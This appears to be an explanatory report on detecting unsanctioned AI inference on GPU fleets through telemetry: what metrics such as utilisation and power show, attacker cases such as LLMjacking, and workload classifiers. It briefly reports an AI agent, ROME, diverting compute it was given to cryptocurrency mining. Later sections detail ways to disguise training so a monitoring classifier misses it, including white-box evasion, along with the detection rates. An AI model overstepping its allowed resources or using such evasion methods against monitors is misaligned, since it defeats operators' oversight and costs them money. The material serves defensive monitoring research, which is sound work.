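# Detecting unsanctioned AI inference through GPU load and system monitoring

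## Unsanctioned inference and the monitoring of GPU fleets

Unsanctioned inference means running an AI model on an organisation's hardware when the hardware's owner, or a rule binding the owner, has not permitted it. Most organisations with many AI machines already record how busy each machine is, how much memory and power it uses, and which programs are running on it. They use these records to find idle machines, catch failing parts and divide the bill between departments. The question is whether the same records can also reveal a language model that somebody is running without permission.

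A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, without changing the weights. Generating a chatbot's answer is inference, and so is summarising a batch of documents overnight with nobody watching. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on any machine with enough memory, so an unsanctioned user may not need any contact with the developer.

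Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. This work usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and people still use them for rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, so a busy GPU is not necessarily running AI.

Telemetry is the stream of readings a machine reports about itself. On GPUs from NVIDIA, the largest maker, counters and sensors on the chip register activity, temperature and power. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip, collects these values. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, passes them to other programs, including nvidia-smi, the command engineers commonly use to see what a GPU is doing. A small monitoring program, often built on NVIDIA's data-centre software DCGM,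 reads the values at short intervals and sends them over the network to a central database, where staff draw graphs and set alarms. Fleet monitoring is this routine collection of load, memory, power and process data from all of an organisation's machines. The best-known reading, GPU utilisation, is the share of a sampling period in which at least one program was executing on the GPU, so a GPU at 100% may be using only a small part of its computing capacity.

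Telemetry describes the activity on a machine. Shared machines usually also have a scheduler, a program that allocates GPUs to the people who request them, which keeps a job record of what it authorised to run, where, when and for whom.

### Four situations

Unsanctioned inference can come about in at least four ways, and they differ a good deal in who the adversary is.

- An intruder breaks into a company's server and installs a model there. The victim pays for the computation, and the intruder uses the output.
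- An employee with a legitimate account runs a model that the employer has not approved, perhaps for private use, perhaps because the approval process is slow.
- An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by running programs itself, diverts capacity that its operator gave it for other work. The developers of an agent called ROME reported such a diversion, though for cryptocurrency mining and not for inference.
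- The operator of a data centre runs a workload that a licence, a regulator's order or an international agreement forbids, and hides it from an outside inspector. Here the owner of the hardware is the adversary, which is why the definition above mentions rules that bind the owner.

Two reports support the claim that intruders install their own AI models on systems they break into, but the reports are not independent, since the named source in both is the same team at Google. The first is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September 2026, which described how attackers were using and stealing AI systems. According to a summary in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google suspects UNC6508, a hacking group with links to China, of breaking into cloud environments and setting up an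 open-weight model inside them. The second is a Financial Times report of 26 September, summarised in Ukrainian in LB.ua's *FT* (2026). According to that summary, criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud-hosted servers and install their own models, and John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google team, said that one case involved a Chinese espionage group.

Running a model on a victim's network appeals to spies partly because the computing is free and partly because it is private. A company that sells access to a model can watch the requests for signs of misuse, but nobody outside the victim's network sees requests to a model running inside it. Detection then depends more on the victim's own security controls, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Ticong adds that UNC6508 had earlier kept its access to some research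 networks for more than a year. She does not name the model, give its size or state whether it ran on GPUs, and she includes no readings from the machines. Her article is evidence that the threat exists, but it does not show how the threat would appear in GPU load data.

The Japanese outlet ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a separate case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that involved the hardware more directly. The intruder stole an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake and used it to enter the victim's Google Cloud account. The intruder then turned on Google's Gemini Enterprise service, started high-performance machines, installed LiteLLM (a program that routes requests to AI models) and opened it to the internet. The intruder also applied for a larger allocation of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs and kept several large machines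 running at the victim's expense. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* describes an April 2026 Mandiant case, quite possibly the same one, in which attackers started powerful GPU machines to keep unauthorised AI processes running.

The ITmedia account involves both a commercial model service and rented hardware, and it does not specify which work, if any, ran on the GPUs. The machines were also new, which matters for monitoring. If staff install a monitoring program on each machine they know about, it will collect nothing from one that an intruder created an hour ago, unless the organisation installs the program automatically or collects readings from the whole cloud account. The first sign of such a machine may well be the bill or an unfamiliar entry in the list of machines.

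### Stolen access to commercial models

LLMjacking sounds similar and was much more common in the news of 2026, but it is mostly a different problem. Sysdig, the security firm that coined the word, defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, programming interfaces or exposed access points. Typically, the thief takes an API key, a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to a model provider, and sends requests in the customer's name. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* explains that the provider treats these requests as ordinary use and bills the customer. The inference runs on the provider's GPUs, so the victim's own GPUs, if it has any, carry no extra load.

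Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant on 2 November, shows how large this theft has become. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* gives the figures, with charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totals of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. One attacker, who supplied stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night, made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or more than 17 a second, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. Even a perfect record of activity on the victim's own GPUs would not include these calls.

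The evidence for this kind of theft is in request logs, bills and account settings. In several of Mandiant's incidents, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers used stolen keys to turn them on, so Mandiant advises defenders to start by watching for changes to AI accounts and services. Bills alone can reveal the theft too late. One group tested the keys it had collected with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

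The boundary is not always clear. Google's researchers list "GPU hardware provisioning" among the attackers' methods, alongside the resale of access, and the ITmedia case shows what that can involve. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an opposite mixture, in which an intruder installed a backdoor that sent its questions to a remote language model and carried out the resulting commands on the local machine. Process lists and network records could reveal the backdoor, but GPU load could not, because the inference happened elsewhere.

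Exposed models are a harder, in-between case. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over models left open to the internet and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. If such a model runs on the victim's own servers, the attackers' requests load the victim's GPUs, but the program doing the work is the approved one, with its usual name and its usual weights in memory. Only the source of the requests, and perhaps their frequency, has changed.

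It is hard to tell which form of theft will grow faster. The researchers Help Net Security quotes expect criminals to prefer LLMjacking to illicit cryptocurrency mining because resold access brings in money quickly. GPU monitoring will miss LLMjacking done with stolen keys. But large companies increasingly want to run customised models on their own servers, and Hultquist expects those servers to become targets too, according to LB.ua. Inference stolen there would show up as load on the owner's GPUs.

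### What an adversary can influence

How far a reading can be trusted depends on what the adversary controls. The adversary usually has one of three levels of access. An ordinary user can start programs on a machine but cannot change the system software. An administrator can change any software on the machine, including the driver and the monitoring program. The owner of the hardware controls the machines, the building, the network and the central database.

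| Level of access | Actual load on the GPU | Process names and lists | Figures the machine reports | Records and meters elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Can shape their own share, through the choice of model, timing and pace | Can give a program an innocent name, but cannot remove it from the list | Cannot alter them | Can describe a job falsely when submitting it |
| Administrator of the machine | Can shape all of it, and can also cap the GPU's power or speed | Can hide or rename any process | Can replace them with false ones | Cannot alter them without access to those systems too |
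| Owner of the hardware | Can shape all of it, across the fleet | Can hide or rename any process | Can replace them with false ones | Can alter job records and the owner's own meters, but not equipment that an outsider controls and protects |

The table applies only when the software works as intended. A user who exploits a flaw in the system can become an administrator, and intruders put much of their effort into doing this. On a rented virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, the administrator can falsify whatever the monitoring program inside it reports. The cloud provider can still take its own measurements from the physical machine, which the virtual machine's administrator does not control.

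The employee usually has an ordinary user's access. An AI agent has whatever access its operator gave it, which is sometimes more than it needs. An intruder may start with any level of access and tends to gain more. The operator who hides work from an inspector has full control of the machine from the start, so the inspector's only independent evidence is external measurement, taken by equipment that software on the machine cannot alter, such as a probe on a power cable. The operator can still change what the probe measures by slowing the hidden work down or running something else alongside it.

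Users with no special privileges can do a good deal to conceal unsanctioned inference without falsifying any readings. If a user runs a small model slowly and at night, for example, the readings are accurate but unremarkable.

### Permission is not a physical property

Even accurate GPU monitoring cannot show by itself whether a workload is sanctioned, because permission depends on people, contracts and policies, which GPU counters do not record. If a server runs the same model on the same prompts twice, once with the owner's approval and once without, the chip performs the same multiplications, occupies the same memory and draws the same power, within the ordinary variation between runs. Similarly, a job whose approval expires at midnight becomes unsanctioned at that moment, although nothing on the GPU changes.

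Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exact. Consider only runs of inference, and write $U$ for the unsanctioned ones, $S$ for the sanctioned ones and $x$ for the full set of GPU readings. Then

$$P(U \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(x \mid U)\,P(U) + P(x \mid S)\,P(S)}.$$

If sanctioned and unsanctioned runs produce the same readings with the same probabilities, then $P(x \mid U) = P(x \mid S)$, these terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and $P(U \mid x) = P(U)$. If the initial estimate is that one run in a thousand is unsanctioned, examining the readings leaves it at one in a thousand, regardless of how many readings there are or how sophisticated the analysis software is.

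In practice, permitted and unsanctioned inference seldom produce exactly the same distribution of readings. Permitted work tends to use certain models on certain machines at certain hours. A model that starts at three in the morning on a machine that normally renders video is suspicious, and readings can reveal it. But the suspicion comes from comparing the readings with the organisation's normal activity, and an adversary who knows the usual patterns can imitate them. If an owner permits no inference at all on some machines, such as a cluster reserved for training, recognising inference there is enough to establish a breach. This is no longer true once the owner approves even one chatbot on those machines.

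Usage habits are a weak guide at present because they are changing fast. Hultquist told the Financial Times that companies are still finding out how much AI they will use, so a sudden jump in computing may look normal to them. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%* reports him saying that intruders can hide in that noise. Ticong makes a similar point about universities and medical research centres, where heavy computing is routine and an unauthorised model is easier to overlook. She advises tracing sudden GPU use, new cloud servers and unexpected costs to an approved project and a named user. This is sensible, but it depends on records, since a GPU reading can only prompt the enquiry.

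Anyone who monitors a fleet for unsanctioned inference has to find out what kind of work is running, whether anyone with the authority to permit it did so, and whether the readings are accurate.

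## What GPU readings show while a language model runs

A data-centre GPU contains a hundred or so processing blocks, or streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each has tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply grids of numbers. A model's weights are stored in the GPU's own memory, which the SMs can read far faster than the server's main memory. A link called PCIe connects the GPU to the rest of the server. Each common reading covers one of these parts, and several measure only how long that part was in use.

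### Utilisation and the activity counters

GPU utilisation shows only whether a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, was executing. A kernel that uses one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors for a whole sample period therefore gives the same 100% reading as a kernel that uses all of them. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the GPU, according to *nvmlUtilization_t*, NVIDIA's documentation page for the coarse NVML figures.

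Operators often collect the figure less frequently than the GPU updates it. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation for the cluster management tool Omnia, gives a default collection interval of 10 seconds. If each reading covers at most one second, readings taken at that interval cover no more than a tenth of the time, so a burst of work lasting a few seconds can go unrecorded.

NVML also reports memory utilisation, a misleading name for the percentage of time during which the GPU was reading or writing its memory. It can be zero when the memory is full. Omnia describes the matching DCGM field as the share of time the memory controller was active, but Alibaba Cloud's *introduction to metrics* describes it as the share of available bandwidth in use, so 450 GB/s on a GPU capable of 900 GB/s would read 50%. NVIDIA's definition supports the first description, so a GPU that constantly moves a little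 data could have a high reading.

DCGM can also read finer hardware counters. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines SM activity as the share of time that a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads on it, averaged over all the multiprocessors. A kernel that fills a fifth of the multiprocessors for the whole interval scores 20%, but its GPU utilisation would be 100%. Threads that are waiting for data still count as active, so a high score may include a lot of waiting. Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores were working. Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory, and in practice it peaks at about 80%.

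Tensor and memory activity distinguish kinds of work that have similar utilisation readings. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a test program that mostly does arithmetic drives an A100 to about 97% engine activity and 93% tensor activity, with memory activity at zero. A model writing text for one user can also keep a GPU busy almost continuously, but memory traffic is heavy and the tensor cores are nearly idle.

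These counters also have limits. DCGM reports averages, once a second by default and at most ten times a second, so a tensor reading of 20% could come from a fifth of the multiprocessors working constantly or from all of them working a fifth of the time. Some GPUs cannot count everything at once, so DCGM alternates between counters and may return zeroes if staff collect readings too often. Collection requires administrator rights. It also conflicts with the tools developers use to measure their programs' performance, so staff may have to pause it, which leaves gaps in the record.

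### Memory, power, temperature, clocks and PCIe

Memory used is the amount of GPU memory that programs have reserved. It changes only when a program claims or releases memory, so infrequent readings miss little. An observer cannot tell from it what the memory contains, and often cannot tell how large the model is. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reserves most of the GPU's memory at startup by default, so memory used can be as high for a small model as for a large one.

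The power reading is the electrical draw of the whole GPU board in watts. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite an error of about ±5% for NVML's figure. Timing is a bigger problem. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, warn that the sensors on A100 and H100 GPUs sample only part of the running time and may average over a window. The main DCGM power field smooths the values further, which flattens peaks shorter than a second, but another DCGM field reports instantaneous power.

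GPU temperature follows power draw with a delay, and it also depends on the cooling and on neighbouring machines. It can confirm that a GPU has been working hard, but it gives little information about the kind of work.

Clock speed is the rate at which the multiprocessors run, and a high clock speed does not always mean heavy work. In the case study in *AIMeter* (2025), the clock was lower and less steady while the GPU drew the most power, because the driver slows the chip to keep it within its power limit. An administrator can also lock the clock at one speed, which removes the pattern.

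PCIe traffic is the rate at which bytes cross the link between the GPU and the server, averaged over an interval. It rises sharply when a program loads a model. Ordinary text generation then produces very little traffic, since the prompt and the answer take up only a few bytes per word. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs exchange intermediate results at every step, usually over a faster link called NVLink, which has its own counters.

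### One job, from loading to waiting

When someone starts a language model on an idle GPU, the program copies the weights from disk through the server's main memory and across PCIe. Memory use climbs, PCIe traffic spikes and utilisation stays low. Wang and colleagues found two fairly level stretches of power draw in this stage, one while the process started and one while it prepared the software, with brief bursts as it compiled its kernels.

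The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (100 tokens make about 75 English words). When a prompt arrives, the model handles it in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

During prefill, the model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache, and it adds to the cache during decode. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) explains that avoiding this repeated arithmetic typically shifts the bottleneck in decode from computation to memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can read its memory.

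Tensor activity and power are high in prefill, then fall in decode while memory activity stays high. GPU utilisation may be near 100% in both phases. When the answer is complete, utilisation drops to zero, but the weights usually remain in memory so that the next request can start quickly. A GPU with a lot of memory in use and no activity for hours may therefore hold a language model, but it may also hold data from a program that a researcher left open.

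Several common setups change this sequence. Reasoning models write a long chain of thinking before the visible answer. *PowerSlider* (2026) reports that this chain is often 10 to 100 times the length of the answer. A two-line reply can therefore follow minutes of decode. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so each GPU shows only one of the two phases. If many prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the stored results for that text and skip most of the prefill.

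### Why one phase waits for arithmetic and the other for memory

A calculation with one model and one GPU explains the difference. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, occupy 16 GB. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, and 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit tensor arithmetic. That last figure applies only when half the weights are zeros in a particular pattern. The figure for ordinary weights, which Wang and colleagues use, is 989 trillion.

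For each pass through the model, the GPU has to read all the weights once. It also has to do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token in the pass. Let $P$ be the number of parameters, $n$ the number of tokens in the pass, $W$ the memory bandwidth and $C$ the peak arithmetic rate. Leaving the KV cache aside, the times for reading and for arithmetic are

$$t_{\text{read}} = \frac{2P}{W}, \qquad t_{\text{arith}} = \frac{2Pn}{C}.$$

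The GPU can read the weights and do the arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long each step takes. Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds for any $n$. In prefill with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, arithmetic takes about 16 milliseconds, so the tensor cores are the bottleneck. In decode for a single user, $n = 1$ and arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the GPU spends almost all of its time waiting for the weights.

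At 4.8 milliseconds a pass, a single stream can produce at most about 209 tokens a second. That takes about 3.3 trillion operations a second, or roughly 0.3% of the GPU's peak. Utilisation still reads close to 100% if the kernels run back to back.

The times are equal when $n = C/W$, which is about 295 tokens for the H100. Prefill is therefore usually limited by arithmetic, but a prompt of 100 tokens is too short to reach that limit. The same formula covers batching, in which the server generates the next token for many users in one pass. With 32 users, each reading of the weights yields 32 tokens, which raises the ceiling to about 6,700 tokens a second and still uses only 11% of the GPU's peak arithmetic throughput.

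The KV cache lowers that ceiling, because each user has a separate cache and the GPU has to read all of them. A typical model of this size has 32 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token, which takes about 131 KB per token across all layers. For 32 users with 4,000 tokens each, the caches total about 17 GB, slightly more than the weights, and the ceiling falls by half.

In practice, kernels do not always run back to back. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) ran several models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. They used a vLLM mode in which the server's CPU launches each kernel separately. For answers of about 1,000 tokens, NVML showed a kernel running less than half of the time for every model and batch size, because the GPU kept waiting for the next launch. The gaps should be smaller with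 larger models, whose kernels run longer, and in vLLM's usual mode, which launches many kernels together. Lowering the GPU's clock speed raised utilisation (the share of time with a kernel running) but left output per second unchanged.

### Measured power

Researchers have studied power more than the other readings, mainly because electricity limits how many servers a data centre can hold. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Azure study, examined whether a provider could install more servers than its power supply could support if all of them peaked at once. According to Vercellino and colleagues, the study found only about 3% of spare capacity in training clusters, where thousands of GPUs peak together, and about 21% in inference clusters. It also identified the two power levels of inference, high while the model processes the prompt and lower while it generates the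 answer.

Newer measurements confirm the two power levels on NVIDIA hardware, but the gap between them varies. AIMeter's case study of Llama 2 7B, which put a 15-second pause between the phases, found that prefill peaked nearly 90 W above decode. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that decode drew roughly 50–60% of rated power for Llama 3.1 8B on A100 and H100 GPUs. Both phases ran at 100% on a Cerebras chip, which has a very different design, so the gap depends partly on the hardware.

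| Activity | GPU | Power per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | H100 | 72.5 W | Vercellino and colleagues |
| Idle with a model loaded | A100 | 72.9 W | Wang and colleagues |
| Idle with a model loaded | H100 | 126.3 W | Wang and colleagues |
| Idle with a model loaded | H200 | 120.9 W | Wang and colleagues |
| Decode, one stream, about 1,000 tokens | H200 | 150–215 W | Ma and colleagues |
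| Decode, batches of up to 32, about 1,000 tokens each | H200 | up to 292 W | Ma and colleagues |
| Decode, large batch, long answers | H200 | approaching 700 W | Ma and colleagues |
| Stress test | H100 | 696 W | Vercellino and colleagues |

The difference of about 54 W between the two idle figures for the H100 is not a reliable measure of the power needed to hold a model in memory, because the figures come from different machines. On another H100 host, where Wang and colleagues had fixed the clock, the loaded idle draw was only 77.8 W. If a GPU idles at 126 W, its memory reading is worth checking because it shows more directly whether a model is loaded.

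In the decode rows, power tracks output only weakly. Ma and colleagues found that going from one stream to 32 cut the energy per token by a factor of more than 20, so output rose far more than power did. Wang and colleagues measured 17- to 72-fold reductions between 1 and 256 simultaneous requests. One more request on a busy server hardly changes the wattage, and once the GPU reaches its power limit, extra work makes requests wait longer instead of raising power.

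Wang and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from the model's size, the number and length of active requests, and a few settings. The median error was 2.7% across the 253 runs used for the fit. Working out those inputs from a power reading is much harder, because a larger model, more requests and longer requests all raise power along the same curve. A reading of 400 W might come from a big model with a few users or a small model with many.

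Training produces a different power pattern from inference, at least in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues used fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as their example. Each cycle began with a short burst of high power while the model processed a batch of examples, followed by a longer, more variable stretch while the program calculated how to adjust the weights. Power fell almost to idle whenever the program saved its progress. During steady inference, power swung repeatedly between prefill and decode levels without those deep drops.

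Both patterns are tidier than they would be in ordinary use. The fine-tuning runs saved their progress every four steps by default, far more often than most real training does. The steady inference runs kept 32 requests running at once, each with an answer of exactly 512 tokens, so they all finished and restarted at nearly the same time. When Wang and colleagues replayed real request logs or used random arrivals, request timing affected the power curve more than any other factor. With sparse or bursty traffic, the GPU fell back to idle between requests.

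Power draw alone does not distinguish inference from training either. Vercellino and colleagues measured servers with four H100 GPUs and two CPUs, rated at 3.52 kW in total. Serving Llama 3 70B at a steady 25 prompts a second took about 2.8 kW, or 80% of the rating. When they simulated whole data centres from their measurements, the inference site peaked at 80% of its rated power and the site for training and fine-tuning at about 73%. The training figure may be low because the fine-tuning method kept moving data between the GPUs and main memory, but the result still refutes the rule that inference always draws less power.

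Over long periods, most of the readings will come from decode. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that decode used nearly all of the energy on a single A100. The 1,000-token prefill in the example above could take as little as about 16 milliseconds, and even DCGM's fastest setting would average it into a 100-millisecond reading.

### Virtual machines and shared GPUs

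A cloud provider may be able to monitor its GPUs less closely than a company can monitor its own servers. When the provider assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, the NVIDIA driver normally runs inside that virtual machine. NVML and DCGM rely on the driver, so their readings go to the customer, and the provider gets them only if the customer installs a program that forwards them. The provider still knows who rented the GPU and for how long, and it can measure the server's power draw. Many servers also have a management chip that can read a GPU's temperature and power without the driver. These sources don't include the list of processes, which stays inside the virtual machine.

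Patel, Choukse and colleagues noted in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, the published version of the POLCA study, that limited GPU readings and controls in virtual machines made reliable power management difficult. Detecting unsanctioned inference would face the same restriction and needs more detail than power management does.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) lets users share a GPU by splitting it into up to seven separate instances, and DCGM can supply readings for the whole GPU or for each instance. If one of seven instances is fully busy and the others are idle, SM activity is close to 100% for that instance but at most about 14% for the whole GPU. On an H100, each of the seven instances has about 10 GB of memory. That is too little for the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, but a version compressed to 4 bits needs only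 4 GB for its weights. The power sensor covers the whole board, so it cannot show which instance is using the electricity.

Users can also share a GPU without partitioning it, in which case their kernels take turns or run side by side. The activity counters then combine everyone's work into one figure, which can't be used to distinguish one user's image processing from another's chatbot.

### Inference without a GPU

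GPU readings do not show inference that runs on a server's CPUs. CPU inference is slower, but memory speed again limits decode, so the same arithmetic applies. A server CPU that can read its main memory at 460 GB/s could produce at most about 29 tokens a second from the 16 GB model, and about 115 from the 4-bit version. Real speeds will be lower, but even a third of 29 tokens a second is faster than most people read.

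The servers that Vercellino and colleagues used had between 384 GB and 1.5 TB of main memory, compared with 320 GB across their four GPUs, so a user willing to accept slower output could run a model too large for the GPUs. The work would appear in processor load, main memory use and processor power, which software reads through a separate interface. In their tests, each processor drew about 64 W when idle and 339 W under full load, an increase that GPU readings do not include.

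## Telling inference from other work by its GPU readings

Training, prefill and decode produce different but overlapping patterns in a GPU's readings, and nobody can compare the graphs of thousands of GPUs by eye. Researchers have therefore built workload classifiers, programs that identify the class of workload that most probably produced a stretch of telemetry. Most are built to detect training, because many proposals for regulating AI would restrict large training runs but not inference. Only part of the evidence from this work applies to the opposite task of detecting hidden inference.

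### How a workload classifier works

The developer starts with recordings of runs whose class is known and cuts them into windows of equal length. If a monitor takes nine kinds of reading once a second, a 30-second window holds 270 numbers. A program reduces these to summary figures called features, such as mean power, the share of the window spent idle and the change in memory use.

Some features measure rhythm. For power readings $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the autocorrelation at a lag of $k$ readings is

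$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-k}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}.$$

The autocorrelation $r_k$ measures how closely a series of readings resembles a copy of itself shifted by $k$ readings. With one reading a second, power that rises and falls every ten seconds gives a high $r_{10}$ and a negative $r_5$. Chat requests that arrive at random should give values nearer zero.

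The developer then gives a learning algorithm the features of each window and its correct class. A common choice is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features (is mean power above 310 W? did memory use grow?) that ends in a class, and the forest combines the results of all the trees. The algorithm finds the questions itself by searching for those that best separate the labelled windows by class.

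Testing comes last, and the result depends heavily on what the developer keeps out of the training data. Neighbouring windows from one run are almost identical, so training on one and testing on the other shows very little. A fair test keeps out whole runs. A harder test keeps out every run of a given program or on a given GPU model. This better matches the work of a monitoring team, which will meet software and hardware it has no recordings of.

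### Training against everything else

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried this on an unusually wide range of work. They used nine NVML readings that can be collected without noticeably affecting the running job: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, multiprocessor and memory clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours.

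Training made up 867 of the runs, and in 421 of those the program disguised its readings. Of the 352 inference runs, 264 involved language models, ranging from the very small TinyLlama to DeepSeek-R1, and the rest covered image classification, speech recognition and image generation. The other 185 runs were scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle GPUs. (The paper gives inconsistent counts of the distinct programs behind these runs, between 149 and 162.)

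Each window yielded 166 features. With 30-second windows and whole runs held out for testing, a random forest of 400 trees correctly sorted 98.2% of windows into training and not training. It identified 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). How much those false positives matter in practice depends on how much permitted work a fleet runs. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. Logistic regression, which draws a single straight boundary through the features, reached 89.8% accuracy, so combinations of readings evidently matter more than any one threshold.

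The 98.2% figure, which the paper introduces as a baseline for undisguised work, must include more than 400 disguised runs, because it covers 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 were undisguised. Those disguised runs were of kinds that also appeared in the training data. For undisguised programs entirely absent from the training data, average accuracy was 97.6%.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each of nine GPU models after training it on the other eight. It scored 100% on eight of them and, on the B200, 99.8% according to their table and 99.4% according to their text. These scores are higher than those from training and testing on a single model, which fell to 95.1% for the laptop chip, probably because many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so the test involved new hardware but mostly familiar software. The classifier transferred less well when trained on only one GPU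 model. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data-centre models, but classifiers trained on a consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre GPUs, scoring below 50%.

All these scores are based on a single "not training" class that includes inference, mining, rendering and idling. Mistaking every chatbot for a rendering job would not lower a classifier's score, so high accuracy at detecting training does not establish high accuracy at detecting inference.

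The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for actual use is more promising for identifying inference. Its first stage separates machine learning from other work, and its second separates training from other machine learning, which is counted as inference. The second stage uses changes in the readings over time rather than absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that it does not overfit to the wattage of particular chips.

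The first stage matters most to someone looking for inference on a machine that renders films, and the 185 runs outside machine learning are a thin basis for it. Only 36 of them were rendering or video work. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test serving many users at once, which they list among the untested workloads and which is the main use of GPUs at any company that runs its own chatbot. This omission could matter because the power curve depends heavily on when requests arrive.

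### Training in disguise

Much of Rahman and Tajdari's work concerned operators who try to disguise training as other work. In each of five rounds, they wrote training programs with altered readings, measured how many the existing classifier missed, and then retrained it with the new examples.

In the first round, the evaders lowered GPU utilisation or made it irregular. In the second, they made training use less memory, run at a lower clock speed or imitate the patterns of mining and scientific computing. In the third, they hid short stretches of training in much longer stretches of inference. In the fourth, they combined several of these methods and spread the work over up to eight GPUs. In the fifth, a white-box attack, they could inspect the classifier and fit their readings to its weaknesses.

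A classifier trained only on honest work recognised between 6% and 96% of the disguised training in the first round, depending on the strategy, and between 0% and 91% in the second. Once the classifier's training data included a strategy, it recognised 100% of the training disguised that way. A real adversary may invent a new strategy, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on each family of strategies after leaving that family out of its training data.

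| What the training data left out | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| One undisguised workload at a time | 97.6% on average |
| One GPU model at a time | 99.4–100% |
| One family of disguised training at a time, 18 families | 95.2% on average |
| The same, with the two white-box families included | 92.2% on average |
| Each white-box family | 43% and 87% |

The averages give every family equal weight, but results vary widely between families. The classifier recognised low-utilisation training, from the first round, only 59% of the time when it had no examples of it. The 43% is for a white-box attack that mixed inference with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The classifier recognised every disguise that used several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time.

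Training on many GPUs is harder to hide because the GPUs must synchronise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that they must share the results of each batch before they can adjust the weights, whereas separate batches of inference don't need to share results. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, this synchronisation made the data centre's power draw swing by tens of megawatts. Rahman and Tajdari attribute their result to recognisable traffic over NVLink, but NVLink traffic is not among their nine readings, so their classifier can only have picked up its indirect effects.

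Some disguises left evidence outside the GPU. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU power reported by NVML with the whole computer's power measured by a smart plug. The rest of the computer drew about 70–80 W during ordinary machine learning and scientific work, but 180–230 W under several disguises that kept the CPU busy.

All of the disguised programs in these rounds did training, so the experiment gives no detection rate for disguised inference. The poor result of the classifier that learned only from honest work is still relevant, because an inference detector built from ordinary recordings would also have seen no disguises. Collecting examples of disguises later improved detection, but for inference somebody would have to create those examples first.

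### The extra cost of training

Rahman and Tajdari expect detection to succeed in the end, and they give a physical argument for this. To train, a program first runs the model forwards on some text, then runs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. For a typical layer, Wang and colleagues count one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to compute how the error depends on the layer's inputs and one to compute how it depends on the weights. Inference runs only the forward pass, so for a model with $P$ parameters it takes about $2P$ operations per token, while training takes about $6P$.

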